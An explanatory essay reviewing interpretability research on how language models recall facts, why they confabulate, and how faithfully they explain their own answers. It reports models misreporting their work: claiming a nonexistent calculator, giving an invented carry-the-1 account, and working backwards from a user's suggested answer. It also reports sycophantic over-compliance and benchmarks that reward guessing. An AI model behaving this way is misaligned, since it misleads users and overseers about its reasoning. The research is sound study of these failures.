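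This account weakens the store explanation, because the model retrieves a loose set of associations and a separate step has to select the right one. For Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, GPT-2 retrieved "Indonesia" and "Jakarta" but also "Thailand" and "Bangkok". Many of the attention heads that do the selecting also hold facts, linking subjects to attributes in their own weights. Geva and colleagues observed this kind of extraction in about 70% of the predictions, so some other process produced the rest.

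### What later studies kept and changed

Choe, Cho and colleagues (2025), in *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?*, repeated these experiments on 17 models. In GPT and Llama models, early MLP layers mattered most at the subject's last token, as before. In Qwen models, and in a DeepSeek model built on Qwen, early attention layers mattered more. The evidence for Qwen is less clear, because restoring the early attention layers had a large effect, but cutting them out of the path hardly reduced it. The team confirmed the role of attention only with a stricter method, which set the output of several layers to zero.

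Theoretical work helps explain why models can differ in this way. *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) describes one design in which an MLP selects the right attribute and another in which attention heads do so without any MLP. In a toy model in *Understanding Contextual Recall in Transformers* (2026), one head raises the score of every answer of the right type, such as every city, and another removes those that don't belong to the subject. So a model can recall facts without a component that works as a store.

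Researchers still describe recall as following the same general order, but no longer as a single chain. *Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises recent findings that several mechanisms make contributions to an answer that add up. A model can therefore give a wrong answer because many weak contributions favour it, even if the model also retrieves the right fact.

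### Dallas, Texas, Austin

Naming the capital of the state containing Dallas requires recalling two facts, and the way Claude 3.5 Haiku reaches "Austin" fits this pathway. "Dallas" brings up Texas, much as "Iron Man" brings up "Marvel" in GPT-2, and the word "capital" supplies the relation.

Lindsey and colleagues tested whether the model processes the place and the relation separately. When they suppressed the features for "capital", the features that favour naming a capital weakened, while those for Texas hardly changed. When they suppressed the features that favour naming a capital, the model completed the sentence with something that wasn't a capital. Replacing Texas with a place that isn't a US state sometimes took a stronger intervention, so this circuit may be partly specialised for states.

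The experiment is stronger evidence for the order of the steps than for the account of how attention heads select an answer. The method copies the model's attention patterns and treats them as fixed, so the graph shows what information reached the last token but not why the heads moved it there. This model also has a more direct path from Dallas to Austin, so it combines two-step recall with something closer to a memorised association.

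### Facts the model never learned

The simplest reason for a recall error is that the model never learned the fact. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia and more than 4 million answers from 13 models. To test whether a model holds a fact, they gave it the passage leading up to the fact and asked it to complete the sentence or answer a question. To test recall, they asked four questions without the passage. The answer to two of them was the item that comes later in the Wikipedia text, and the answer to the other two was the earlier item.

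If $g(q)$ is the share of a model's answers to question $q$ that are right, the two definitions are:

$$\text{holds the fact:}\quad g(q) > 0.5 \ \text{ for at least one question with the passage}$$

$$\text{knows the fact:}\quad g(q) > 0.5 \ \text{ for all four questions without it}$$

The 1-billion-parameter version of Google's Gemma 3 lacked 85% of the facts, and the 27-billion-parameter version lacked 23%. Leading models GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro held 95 to 98%, but without written reasoning they failed to recall between a quarter and a third of the facts. With reasoning, they still failed to recall 11 to 12%.

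The definitions make this contrast larger, because a model needs only one success to hold a fact but four to know it. The passages, which average 116 words, may also help a model guess, although the team tried to exclude guessable facts. Developers are also likely to favour Wikipedia in training. The leading models probably lack many more facts about obscure people or local events, so "it never learned that" remains a good explanation for errors on such questions, though it doesn't explain whether the model declines to answer.

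Calderon and colleagues found a different pattern for rare facts within Wikipedia when they compared facts from the least visited fifth of pages with facts from the most visited fifth. Gemini 3 Pro held 94.5% of the rare facts and 99.5% of the popular ones. Of the facts it held, it recalled 63.3% of the rare ones and 84.6% of the popular ones without reasoning, a gap of more than 21 points compared with 5 points for the facts held.

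### Facts the model holds but does not retrieve

Calderon and colleagues studied only what the models wrote. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, looked for unexpressed facts in the internal activity of three open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. For about 1,700 questions, they sampled 1,000 answers each and added the right answer if the model had not written it. They then ranked the answers by several scores, and defined a model's knowledge as the share of pairs in which the right answer scores higher than the wrong one:

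$$K = \frac{\text{pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all pairs of a right and a wrong answer}}$$

One question was which company makes the Volvo B58. The B58 is a bus from Volvo Buses, but BMW makes an engine with the same name. The table lists the scores for Gemma 2 9B.

| Answer | Correct? | Probability of writing it | Score from a probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| BMW | No | 0.761 | 0.024 |
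| Volvo | Yes | 0.012 | 0.080 |
| BMW Group | No | 0.001 | 0.065 |
| Stellantis | No | about 0 | 0.002 |
| BMW engines | No | about 0 | 0.028 |
| Volvo Buses | Yes | about 0 | 0.465 |

Two right and four wrong answers make eight right-wrong pairs. The model's probabilities order three of them correctly, so $K$ is 3/8, while the probe orders all eight correctly. Across all questions, $K$ was on average 40% higher for the probe than for the best score based on the model's output probabilities. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer first even though the model had not written it once in 1,000 attempts, which looks like an extreme expression failure.

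Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) warn in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* that probes can make such gaps look deeper than they are. They asked a Qwen model with 0.6 billion parameters whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises, and it always answered "yes". A probe ranked a valid conclusion above an invalid one 96% of the time, but the difference between the model's own logits for "yes" and "no" did so 89% of the time, so the knowledge was not deeply hidden. The model had a strong bias towards "yes", and correcting it with a single number raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, the probe improved on the logits by only about one percentage point.

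A constant bias of this kind can't explain the gap that Gekhman and colleagues found, because they compared answers to the same question, and a constant would cancel out. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own conclusions, ten simple features of the text, such as its length and format, predicted correctness about as well as probes or better. This may matter for Gekhman and colleagues' result, because the right answers they added came from a database, while the wrong ones came from the model. A probe might partly have learned to recognise the style of database entries, so the 9% could be too high.

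Experiments with written reasoning, which don't use probes, also support the idea that models store facts they fail to retrieve. In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) asked models simple factual questions that need no intermediate steps. Reasoning helped at least as much on these questions as on complex ones. The team then replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length. This raised accuracy from 20.6% to 26.2% on one set of questions and from 45.7% to 55.4% on another. The repeated text contained no information about the answers, so the model must have retrieved them from its weights. The extra tokens gave it more computation before answering, although very long fillers helped less.

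Real reasoning worked better than filler because the model often wrote down related facts, which made the answer easier to retrieve. But reasoning that contained invented facts was much more likely to end in a wrong answer. Calderon and colleagues found that in models trained to reason, reasoning recovered 40 to 65% of the facts that a model held but could not recall directly, and at most 20% of those it did not hold. *Improving Parametric Knowledge Access in Reasoning Language Models* (2026) reports that such models don't use their best reasoning for recall by default, and that further training can improve it.

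### When a commoner association wins

A model can also give a wrong answer because it has learned something similar too well. *Pierce the Mists, Greet the Sky* (Huang, Yan and colleagues, 2025) studies this effect, called knowledge overshadowing, with a method named PhantomCircuit. In the paper's example, a model answers "Beijing" when asked for China's most important economic centre, because it associates important Chinese centres with Beijing more strongly than it associates the economic centre with Shanghai.

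To rule out bad data as the cause, the team trained small models from scratch on artificial statements made of random tokens. Each rare statement shared its background with 5, 25 or 100 common ones and differed from them in one token, which determined the right answer. The training data always paired the rare statement with its right answer. The team measured how often the model gave the common answer to the rare prompt, relative to how often it gave that answer where it was correct:

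$$\text{overshadowing} = \frac{P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{rare prompt})}{P(\text{common answer} \mid \text{common prompt})}$$

Early in training, this figure often approached 100%, meaning the models answered nearly every rare prompt as if it were a common one, but it later fell to zero. Common statements account for most of the total error at first, so training mainly reduces their error. Rare statements then account for more of the error that remains, so training corrects them later. As the models recovered, attention heads appeared that focused on the distinguishing token, and some of these heads disappeared when overshadowing grew.

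The experiment shows that a model can confabulate even when its training data contains no false statements. It is weaker evidence of how often this happens in commercial models. Huang and colleagues suggest that many rare facts remain overshadowed in large models because the training text is so varied that the model trains little on each one. But the models they trained had at most 2.8 billion parameters, and the effect disappeared with enough training.

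Bhatia, Sripada and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Semantics Tracing*, describe similar errors in ordinary language. For example, the words "Elon" and "tech" led a model to Elon Musk when the prompt concerned the less famous Elon Ganor. They traced how the wrong association overtakes the right one from layer to layer, and found that models in which the right association was weaker confabulated more often (correlation −0.863). This strong correlation is unsurprising because they measured the right association's share of the total strength in the last layer, just before the model writes its answer, where a low share should nearly always come with more errors.

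### Facts that come out in one direction

A model may correctly say where Oasis played its first gig but fail to name the band that played its first gig at the Boardwalk. Berglund and colleagues called this the reversal curse after finding that models trained on "A is B" often fail to learn "B is A". Calderon and colleagues found that GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of the facts it had stored when the question followed the order of the Wikipedia text, and 74% when the question reversed that order. Reasoning reduced the difference from 9 points to 2.

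The recall pathway may explain why direction matters. Early layers add attributes to the name in the question. A model that learned to add "Boardwalk" to "Oasis" may not have learned to add "Oasis" to "Boardwalk", because that requires a different key and value. A database can be searched from either side, so the reversal curse is evidence against the database version of the store explanation.

Calderon and colleagues argue that models store the link in both directions but fail to recall it. Their evidence is that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones when the models could choose from several answers. This isn't conclusive, because the multiple-choice options include "Oasis". The model can start from that name, retrieve "Boardwalk" in the direction it learned, and match it to the question. To show that the reverse link exists, researchers would have to find "Oasis" in the model's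 activity when the prompt contains only the club's name.

### When the first step comes too late

To answer a two-step question, a model must compute the result of the first step before the layers that perform the second. If it computed "Texas" only after the layers that link states to their capitals, it could store both facts and still fail to name Austin.

*Too Late to Recall* (2025) uses this idea to explain errors by models that answer questions about pictures. Such a model has to recognise what a picture shows before it can recall a fact about it. The researchers found that text-only language models use early layers at the name's tokens and later layers at the last token, as Meng and colleagues also found. In the LLaVA models, which add picture input to a language model, only the later layers were active in this way. By the time such a model has recognised the picture's subject, the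 early layers that would add facts about it have already run. The language model inside may therefore store a fact that the combined model can't recall.

Writing out the reasoning can avoid this problem, as it can in letter counting, because a model that has written "Texas" can start the second step from that word.

### Why finding a fact does not show where to edit it

Hase and colleagues tested whether editing the layer where a fact seems to be stored is the best way to change it, as would be expected if each fact were stored in one place. They took 652 facts that GPT-J completed correctly, used causal tracing to find the layers where each fact seemed to be stored, and edited various layers with ROME. They then measured how far each edit raised the probability of the new answer towards 100%. Facts that seemed to be stored at layer 6, the usual choice for editing this model, were no easier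 to edit there, and the correlation was slightly negative (−0.13).

The choice of layer to edit explained 94.7% of the variation in success by itself. Adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%. Edits achieved more than 96% of the possible increase in nearly every layer the team tried, including layers where tracing had found little. One likely reason is that each layer adds to the residual stream, so an edit at any of many points can add a strong push towards "Paris" without removing what the model had learned about Seattle. A successful edit therefore doesn't confirm where the model stored the fact, although Meng and colleagues had offered ROME's success as support for their account.

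Researchers have continued to edit models without this foundation. *CounterMoral* (2026), which tests whether editing can change a model's moral judgements, applies ROME to a software package's default layer and skips causal tracing. Methods like ROME can reliably make a model give a new answer to a particular question. Researchers usually check that the new answer appears when they reword the question and that similar facts stay the same. These checks don't show whether the model also changes its answers about things that follow from the new fact. For example, a model edited to place the Space Needle in Paris should also say that visitors there pay in euros. Huang and colleagues mention a newer method, CaKE, that is designed to make models use edited facts in further reasoning.

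Edits also leave traces in the weights. According to *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025), ROME's change to the matrix has such a simple structure that researchers can tell which layer someone edited and what kind of fact they changed. An edit that covers up the old answer may not be enough for someone legally required to delete a fact.

### Store, blurred copy or bad data?

The store explanation is right that facts are in the weights and that a small change there can alter an answer. Calderon and colleagues also found support for one of its predictions, with no significant difference between questions worded like the Wikipedia text and natural rewordings in any of 104 tests. But when leading models answer wrongly, the fact usually isn't missing from the weights, at least for facts from Wikipedia. More than 70% of GPT-5.2's errors were about facts it had stored, and the share was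 larger in stronger models.

The blurred-copy analogy fits small models better. Compression should lose more detail when there is less room, and the smallest Gemma 3 model did lack far more facts than the larger ones. Overshadowing also resembles blurring, since the model replaces a rare fact with a similar, more common one. But the analogy can't explain why a model gives more right answers after writing "Let me think." many times, because waiting does not restore detail that an image has lost.

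The bad-data explanation is the least tested of the three. Models can learn falsehoods from their training text, but none of these experiments measured how often that causes a wrong answer. When a model completes a Wikipedia passage correctly but gets the same fact wrong when asked about it, it evidently learned the right version. Overshadowing shows that training data can cause an error even when every statement in it is true, because some statements are much more common than others. To find out how many errors come from false text, researchers would have to collect wrong answers from a model with public training data and search the data for each one.

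## Why models make up answers instead of saying they do not know

When a language model can't produce a fact, it often makes up an answer instead of saying that it doesn't know. Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3 for the birthday of Adam Kalai, the paper's lead author, and told it to respond only if it knew. In three attempts it gave 3 July, 15 June and 1 January, all of which are wrong because Kalai's birthday is in autumn.

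Some people explain such confabulations by saying that a model has no idea what it knows. If so, its internal activity would look the same whether or not it could answer. Others say that it always guesses, in which case it would never decline a question for lack of information. Still others say that it lies, in which case some signal inside it should mark the answer as false while it writes the answer anyway.

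The models' written answers already gave some evidence against the first explanation. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (Yin, Sun and colleagues, 2023) tested 20 models, including GPT-3 and LLaMA, and found that they had some ability to recognise the limits of their knowledge, though people were considerably better. Later studies looked for the source of that ability inside the models.

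### Refusing by default

Lindsey and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Haiku with the name Michael Batkin, which it did not recognise. Given plain text to continue, without the usual chat format, the model completed "Michael Batkin plays the sport of" with "Pickleball" and went on to describe the game. When they asked in the chat format which sport Batkin plays, it apologised and said it could not find a record of such a sports figure.

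The attribution graph for the start of the apology shows two competing paths. Features related to sport push the model towards naming a sport, but a group of "can't answer" features pushes it more strongly towards the apology. The "can't answer" features are also active in other texts where an assistant questions a user's premise or says it lacks information.

The "can't answer" features get much of their input from features that are active on almost any prompt in the chat format. Declining is therefore the model's default before it processes the particular question. Features for unfamiliar names also push the model toward declining, and they seem to activate by default whenever a name appears.

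When the question is about Michael Jordan, features specific to Jordan activate others that represent a known person or a known answer. These inhibit the "can't answer" and unfamiliar-name features, and the model answers "Basketball". The circuit only has to recognise something familiar and cancel the refusal, without detecting that a fact is missing.

The team tested this by activating and suppressing the known-answer features. Activating them on the Batkin question made the model name a seemingly random sport, sometimes chess. Suppressing them on the Jordan question sometimes made it produce words such as "Hypothetical" or "Underspecified" instead of the sport. Both results fit the circuit and are hard to reconcile with the idea that the model has no internal signal of what it can answer.

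However, activating the unfamiliar-name features on the Jordan question was not enough to make the model refuse. The interventions also had to be much stronger than the features' normal activity. Lindsey and colleagues conclude that they have found only part of the mechanism.

### A familiar name and an unknown answer

The same circuit may explain how the model makes up an answer. When asked to name a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, Haiku gave "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks". That is a famous paper in Karpathy's field, deep learning, but he did not write it. When asked the same about Josh Batson, a less famous researcher who co-wrote the study, the model declined to name one.

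On the Batson question, the known-answer features were inactive. When the team activated them, the model invented a paper. On the Karpathy question, several of these features were active without intervention, though more weakly than for Jordan. They inhibited the refusal. When the team heavily suppressed these features, the "can't answer" features became more active and the model eventually refused.

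Lindsey and colleagues tentatively suggest that Karpathy's name was familiar enough to cancel the model's refusal, even though the model could not recall any of his papers. The model then produced a plausible title. "It guesses" describes that last step fairly well, but it doesn't explain why the model guessed for Karpathy and declined for Batson. This is a single naturally occurring confabulation, so we can't tell from it how many others arise this way.

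### The same signal in other models

Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024), in *Do I Know This Entity?*, had already found similar signals in Google's Gemma 2 models. They used sparse autoencoders, which are small networks that rewrite a model's internal activity as a sum of a few directions chosen from many thousands. The team asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. A name counted as known if a model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if it got every fact wrong. Each direction then received a score:

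$$s = f_{\text{known}} - f_{\text{unknown}}$$

Here $f$ is the share of names on which the direction is active. A high score means the direction is active mostly on known names, and the reverse difference picks out directions for unknown names. The team looked for directions that scored well on all four types of name and found the best in the middle layers. In the 2-billion-parameter model, the unknown-name direction was active on "Michael Joordan" and on a film called "20 Angry Men". It was also more active on 283 songs released after the models' training data ended.

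These directions came from the base model, which has learned only to continue text, but they also controlled refusals in the chat version. On 100 questions about unknown names, adding the unknown-name direction made the smaller chat model refuse almost every time. Changing the weights so that no component could write to that direction greatly reduced refusals. Adding the known-name direction on a question about a made-up player called Wilson Brown made the model invent details instead of refusing.

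Chat training appears to reuse a signal the base model already has. A base model may therefore distinguish known from unknown names internally but still complete a sentence about an unknown one, because it was never trained to decline.

The signal also seems to affect recall. The attention heads that carry facts from the name to the end of the prompt attend more to known names than to unknown ones. Adding the unknown-name direction reduced this attention even when the name was known. An incorrect signal could therefore keep the model from recalling a fact it has learned, as well as let it make up an answer when it hasn't learned one.

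As in Haiku, the interventions were large, about twice the size of the residual stream. Adding the known-name direction reduced refusals only slightly, and the effects were weaker in the 9-billion-parameter Gemma and in Llama 3.1 8B. Lindsey and colleagues describe their results as corroborating those of Ferrando and colleagues. This support is useful because the two teams used different models and tools. But Ferrando and colleagues discarded names for which a model got only one fact right, and a familiarity signal is likely to mislead on names the model has learned very little about, as it did with Karpathy's.

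### Familiarity and truth

A familiarity signal that separates Batkin from Jordan may not separate true answers from false ones. Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, argue that internal signals mainly reflect whether a model is recalling something it has learned. In their example, a model that has learned to associate Barack Obama strongly with Chicago can use that association to answer correctly that he studied there, or wrongly that he was born there.

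The team gave Llama 3 8B 12,293 sentences to complete and sorted its errors by how much they depended on the subject's name. To measure this, the team blocked attention from later tokens to the name and recorded how much the model's predictions changed. It called an error associated if the change was larger than the average for correct answers, because the model had relied on something it linked to the name, and unassociated otherwise. The model gave 3,506 correct answers and made 1,406 associated errors and 7,381 unassociated ones.

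Researchers then tried several ways of telling errors from correct answers. The table reports AUROC, the probability that a detector gives a higher error score to a randomly chosen error than to a randomly chosen correct answer. Random guessing scores 0.5.

| What the detector used | Associated errors | Unassociated errors |
|---|---|---|
| Internal activity at the name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
| Attention to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
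| Internal activity at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Popularity of the subject | 0.48 | 0.87 |

The detectors worked well when the model had little relevant information, but poorly when it had relied on a misleading association. The model was also about as confident in errors caused by these associations as in correct answers, so a user can't rely on its confidence to spot them.

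Training the model to decline gave a similar result. Cheang and colleagues trained it to refuse questions that had produced unassociated errors, while keeping its correct answers. On new questions, it refused 82% of those that had led to unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had led to associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it refused among questions it had previously answered correctly. When they trained it on associated errors instead, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated errors.

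Some of this is unsurprising, because the sorting method labels an error "associated" when the model uses the name much as it does in correct answers. Cheang and colleagues acknowledge this for their attention results. They also disturbed the activity at the name and at the last token, which the sorting had not used directly, and associated errors again behaved like correct answers.

Associated errors made up 16% of all errors and were more common for subjects with more Wikipedia page views. In the most viewed group, the model gave associated errors on 14% of prompts and unassociated errors on 34%, so nearly three in ten errors were of the kind that detectors tend to miss. People probably ask about popular subjects more often, and wrong answers about them are harder to detect from the model's own signals.

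Still, models do appear to contain some information about truth. The best detector of associated errors reached 0.69, well above chance, and Gekhman and colleagues' probes could often rank right answers above wrong ones. The claim that a model "has no idea what it knows" is therefore wrong for clearly unknown subjects, but closer to the truth when the model has learned a lot about a subject and recalls the wrong part of it.

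### Neurons that predict confabulation

Other researchers have looked for single neurons that are more active when a model makes something up. Gao, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *H-Neurons*, asked six open models trivia questions ten times each. For each model they kept 1,000 questions with a right answer every time and 1,000 with a wrong answer every time, leaving out refusals. They then measured each neuron's contribution to its MLP layer's output while the model wrote the answer:

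$$c_j = \frac{\lVert h^{(j)} \rVert}{\lVert h \rVert}$$

Here $h$ is the layer's output and $h^{(j)}$ is neuron $j$'s contribution to it. A classifier trained to use few neurons then selected those whose contributions best predicted a wrong answer, which were fewer than one in a thousand. On new trivia questions, classifiers using these neurons were right 70 to 84% of the time, compared with 56 to 68% for classifiers using the same number of random neurons.

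The team also asked the models about things that don't exist, such as a medicine with an invented name. The classifiers detected the made-up answers 72 to 97% of the time in five of the models but 43% of the time in Llama 3.1 8B, where classifiers using random neurons did better. In one Mistral model, a classifier using random neurons reached 81%, so a high score on this test doesn't necessarily mean that the selected neurons are special.

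Gao and colleagues multiplied the activity of these neurons by factors from 0 to 3. Stronger activity generally made the models more likely to accept a false premise, such as that cats have feathers. The models also became more likely to follow a misleading passage, abandon a correct answer when a user objected, and comply with harmful requests. The researchers call these behaviors over-compliance. In their view, the neurons make a model more likely to give users what they ask for, and making up facts is one result.

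The effect didn't rise steadily in every model, and the team found that simply suppressing the neurons was not an adequate remedy. The team also found that the same neurons predicted errors in the base models, before any chat training, so chat training can't have created the whole tendency, though it may have strengthened it.

*Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them* (Cavus, Sabu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the search in two models with 4 billion parameters each, Gemma 3 and its medical version, MedGemma. The classifiers used two to nine neurons and again predicted wrong answers. In Gemma 3, the AUROC was 0.97 for biomedical questions, 0.81 for trivia and 0.63 for questions people had typed into a search engine.

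But other neurons would also have worked. Of the 22 neurons selected in Gemma across the three kinds of question, 19 closely followed the activity of unselected neurons. When several neurons rise and fall together, this kind of classifier tends to keep one and discard the others more or less arbitrarily. Refitting it to resampled data often produced a different set, and no neuron was selected for all three kinds of question.

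Switching off the selected neurons lowered Gemma's trivia accuracy from 49.6% to 47.2%. If these neurons caused false answers, one might expect accuracy to rise. However, Cavus and colleagues counted refusals as wrong, so a model that declined more often would also have scored lower. They also switched off every neuron the classifier used, including any that predicted correct answers, whereas Gao and colleagues intervened only on those that predicted errors. Switching off random neurons in the same layers lowered accuracy to 48.2%, so the effect specific to the selected neurons was small. The follow-up supports the claim that a few neurons can predict confabulation, but not the claim that a particular set of neurons produces it.

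### Why training produces guesses

Kalai and colleagues argue that a base model would make errors even if everything in its training text were true, because writing a true statement is at least as hard as recognising one.

To show this, they turn any language model into a true-or-false classifier. The classifier accepts a statement if the model gives it more than a certain probability. The test material is half true statements and half random errors. The model's error rate when it writes is then related to the classifier's:

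$$\text{err}_{\text{writing}} \geq 2\,\text{err}_{\text{classifying}} - \frac{|V|}{|E|} - \delta$$

$|V|$ is the number of acceptable answers to a question and $|E|$ is the number of wrong ones. A birthday question has two acceptable answers, the right date and "I don't know", and 364 wrong ones, so $|V|/|E|$ is tiny. The last term, $\delta$, measures how far the model's probabilities depart from the frequencies in its training text, and ordinary training pushes it towards zero. If a birthday never appeared in the text, no pattern separates the true date from the false ones, so the classifier will be wrong nearly half the time and the model will be wrong nearly every time it writes the date.

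Some birthdays do appear, but only once. Kalai and colleagues use an idea from Alan Turing, that the share of items seen exactly once in a sample estimates the chance that the next item will be new. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear only once, a base model should get at least about 20% of birthday questions wrong. The full result subtracts some corrections:

$$\text{err} \geq s - \frac{2}{|E|} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

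Here $s$ is the share that appears once and $N$ is the number of examples. With $\delta$ at zero, a 20% share guarantees an error rate of at least about 19% for a billion examples, but only about 8% for a million. The simple rule is therefore a good approximation only for very large collections of facts.

Like the overshadowing experiments, this result counts against the view that confabulation must come from false training text. The result also depends on a narrow definition of truth. *Innovation* (2026) points out that an earlier version of the theory counted any statement in the training distribution as a fact. Under that definition, a model trained on Wikipedia would confabulate whenever it wrote something that Wikipedia doesn't contain, even if it was true. The 2025 version separates valid statements from errors but still assumes that the training text contains no errors.

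A base model could avoid all errors by always writing "I don't know", but it would be a poor model of the text it was trained on. Developers can train the model further to admit when it doesn't know, but Kalai and colleagues argue that developers have too little reason to do so because the usual tests reward guessing. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined gave no credit for admitting ignorance.

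On such a test, a right answer earns one point and anything else earns none. A model with probability $p$ of being right expects $p$ points from guessing and zero from declining. Even a random guess at a birthday has a 1-in-365 chance of earning a point. Kalai and colleagues propose telling the model to answer only if its confidence exceeds a threshold $t$, and taking away $t/(1-t)$ points for a wrong answer. Guessing then pays only if

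$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t} > 0, \quad \text{which simplifies to} \quad p > t$$

For a threshold of 0.75, the penalty is 3 points. At 60% confidence, the expected score for answering is $0.6 - 0.4 \times 3 = -0.6$ points, so the model should decline.

In OpenAI's announcement of the paper, Kalai and colleagues compare two of the company's models on SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions. The last row of the table shows what each model would score per 100 questions if each wrong answer subtracted one point.

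| | gpt-5-thinking-mini | o4-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Declined to answer (%) | 52 | 1 |
| Right (%) | 22 | 24 |
| Wrong (%) | 26 | 75 |
| Score with a one-point penalty | −4 | −51 |

On this test, the older o4-mini would rank slightly ahead of gpt-5-thinking-mini by accuracy alone, although it gave nearly three times as many wrong answers. "It always just guesses" fairly describes only o4-mini, since gpt-5-thinking-mini declined more than half the questions. How often a model guesses depends on how its developer trained it.

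The training account fits the circuit in Haiku quite well. A model that has learned to continue text tends to complete the sentence about Batkin with some sport. Chat training then adds a default refusal, which familiar names suppress. Tests that don't penalise errors would favour a refusal that is easy to suppress. This last link is an inference, since Kalai and colleagues did not examine circuits, and Lindsey and colleagues did not vary how training rewarded the model.

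The way tests are scored can explain why models generally tend to answer, but not why Haiku answered about Karpathy and declined about Batson. The circuit explains that difference, but not why training left the refusal so easy to cancel. Kalai and colleagues' example of the Māori language suggests why such cases are hard. A small model that has learned no Māori can decline a question in it, while a model that has learned some has to determine whether it has learned enough to answer.

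### Whether a confabulation is a lie

Lying means saying something you believe is false in order to mislead. If confabulation were lying, researchers should at least find a signal inside the model that conflicts with its answer. In the Karpathy example, they found that the features for a known answer were active, which is closer to the opposite. Cheang and colleagues' associated errors also resembled ordinary recall.

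Other made-up answers come with an internal sign of uncertainty. Ferrando and colleagues found a direction in a Gemma chat model whose activity before an answer helped predict whether it would be wrong (AUROC 0.73). In ordinary text, the same direction is active on statements that something is unknown, such as a report that the cause of a fire is still under investigation. A model can therefore give a definite answer while a signal associated with missing information is active. This is more like bluffing in an exam than lying, but the signal is too unreliable to show that any particular answer is a bluff.

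Gao and colleagues compare over-compliance to how people may lie to make a good impression. Their experiments partly support the comparison, because the same neurons affected both inventing facts and giving in to a user's objections. But a model can tend to supply whatever a prompt asks for without intending to mislead. Even when a model holds the right answer but doesn't write it, the cause may be poor retrieval. The experiments used ordinary factual questions, so they can't rule out deliberate deception when a model would gain from it.

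### The seahorse emoji

There is no seahorse emoji, but in 2025 users discovered that when they asked ChatGPT whether there was one, it would insist that there was, write the wrong emoji, correct itself and try again. According to *llms and the seahorse emoji*, which quotes an analysis by the programmer Theia Vogel, a formal proposal for one was rejected in 2018. GPT-5 and Claude were among the models that treated the emoji as real.

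Popular explanations soon followed. Futurism presented the behaviour as a willingness to bend the truth to satisfy the user. Know Your Meme's *Asking AI if There's a Seahorse Emoji* reports a theory that the model splits the word into "sea" and "horse", produces the tropical fish emoji, and then follows a common pattern of correcting itself.

*Is there a seahorse emoji?* reproduces a different explanation, which it credits to Brian Huang. In this account, a model must bring its residual stream close to the vector for the token it is about to write. For a seahorse emoji, it combines "seahorse" and "emoji". No token in the vocabulary stands for a seahorse emoji, so a token for something similar gets the highest score, and the model writes another emoji.

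Unlike in the Karpathy example, the model here forms the concept it is trying to write, but its vocabulary has no token for it. A check for familiarity would not help, because seahorses and emoji are both familiar. Once the wrong emoji is in the text, the model processes it as input, which probably explains why it starts to correct itself. Another attempt fails for the same reason as the first.

The missing token explains the wrong emoji but not why the model first answered that a seahorse emoji exists. Vogel suggests that models may have learned this from the many people who believe it, or may have inferred it from the other sea animals that have emoji. If the first is true, the bad-data explanation is partly right. Vogel's analysis used the logit lens, which can show a seahorse-like combination forming in the middle layers but can't by itself show that the combination causes the wrong emoji.

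## What models say about their own mistakes

When a chatbot makes a mistake, many people ask it why. It usually replies with a fluent explanation, but it can make up the explanation, just as it can make up a research paper. To test an explanation, researchers have to compare it with what happened inside the model, and they have done this in only a few cases.

After Claude 3.5 Haiku answered that 36 + 59 is 95, Lindsey and colleagues asked it how it got that. The model replied that it had added 6 and 9, "carried the 1", and then added the tens. The team's attribution graph for the 95 in this conversation showed separate paths for the answer's size and last digit, as it had when the model was given only the sum, and not the school method the model had described.

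### Doing a task and describing it

Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to how the model learned each skill. It learned to write explanations by imitating those in its training text, where people describe carrying the 1, but it learned to add as training adjusted its weights to produce correct sums. Nothing in this training compares the explanation with the circuit, so the model can learn both skills well without connecting them.

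*What Would Falsify It?* (2026) points out that a model writes its explanation in further passes through its layers, after it has given the answer, and that these passes may not use whatever produced the answer. Within one conversation, attention heads can still reach the internal activity at earlier tokens, so the information may be available. But the model could also make up a plausible explanation from the answer alone. If the explanation leaves out a possible cause, a reader can't tell whether the model ignored it or used it without mentioning it.

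The exchange about 36 + 59 is a single example, and the model's answer was correct. It shows that a model's confident explanation can be false, but not how often models' explanations of their errors are false.

### Three calculations with written steps

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Since these steps can influence the answer, they might be more trustworthy than an explanation given afterwards. Lindsey and colleagues traced three examples of such reasoning in Haiku.

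In one example, the model had to find the square root of 0.64. The graph shows that it computed the square root of 64, which matches the step it wrote.

Another problem required the cosine of 23423, which the model can't calculate directly. The model claimed to have used a calculator, although it had none, and the graph shows no sign of a real calculation. The team calls this bullshitting, in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense of making something up without regard for the truth. The graph may have missed some computation. For example, the model could have favoured certain digits because cosines are often close to 1 or −1.

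In the last example, the model had to multiply the same cosine by 5, and the user mentioned having worked out the answer by hand and got 4. The model gave the cosine as 0.8. Its written steps run forwards, but the graph runs backwards from the user's answer:

$$\text{written: } \cos(23423) = 0.8,\quad 0.8 \times 5 = 4$$

$$\text{traced: } 4 \div 5 = 0.8$$

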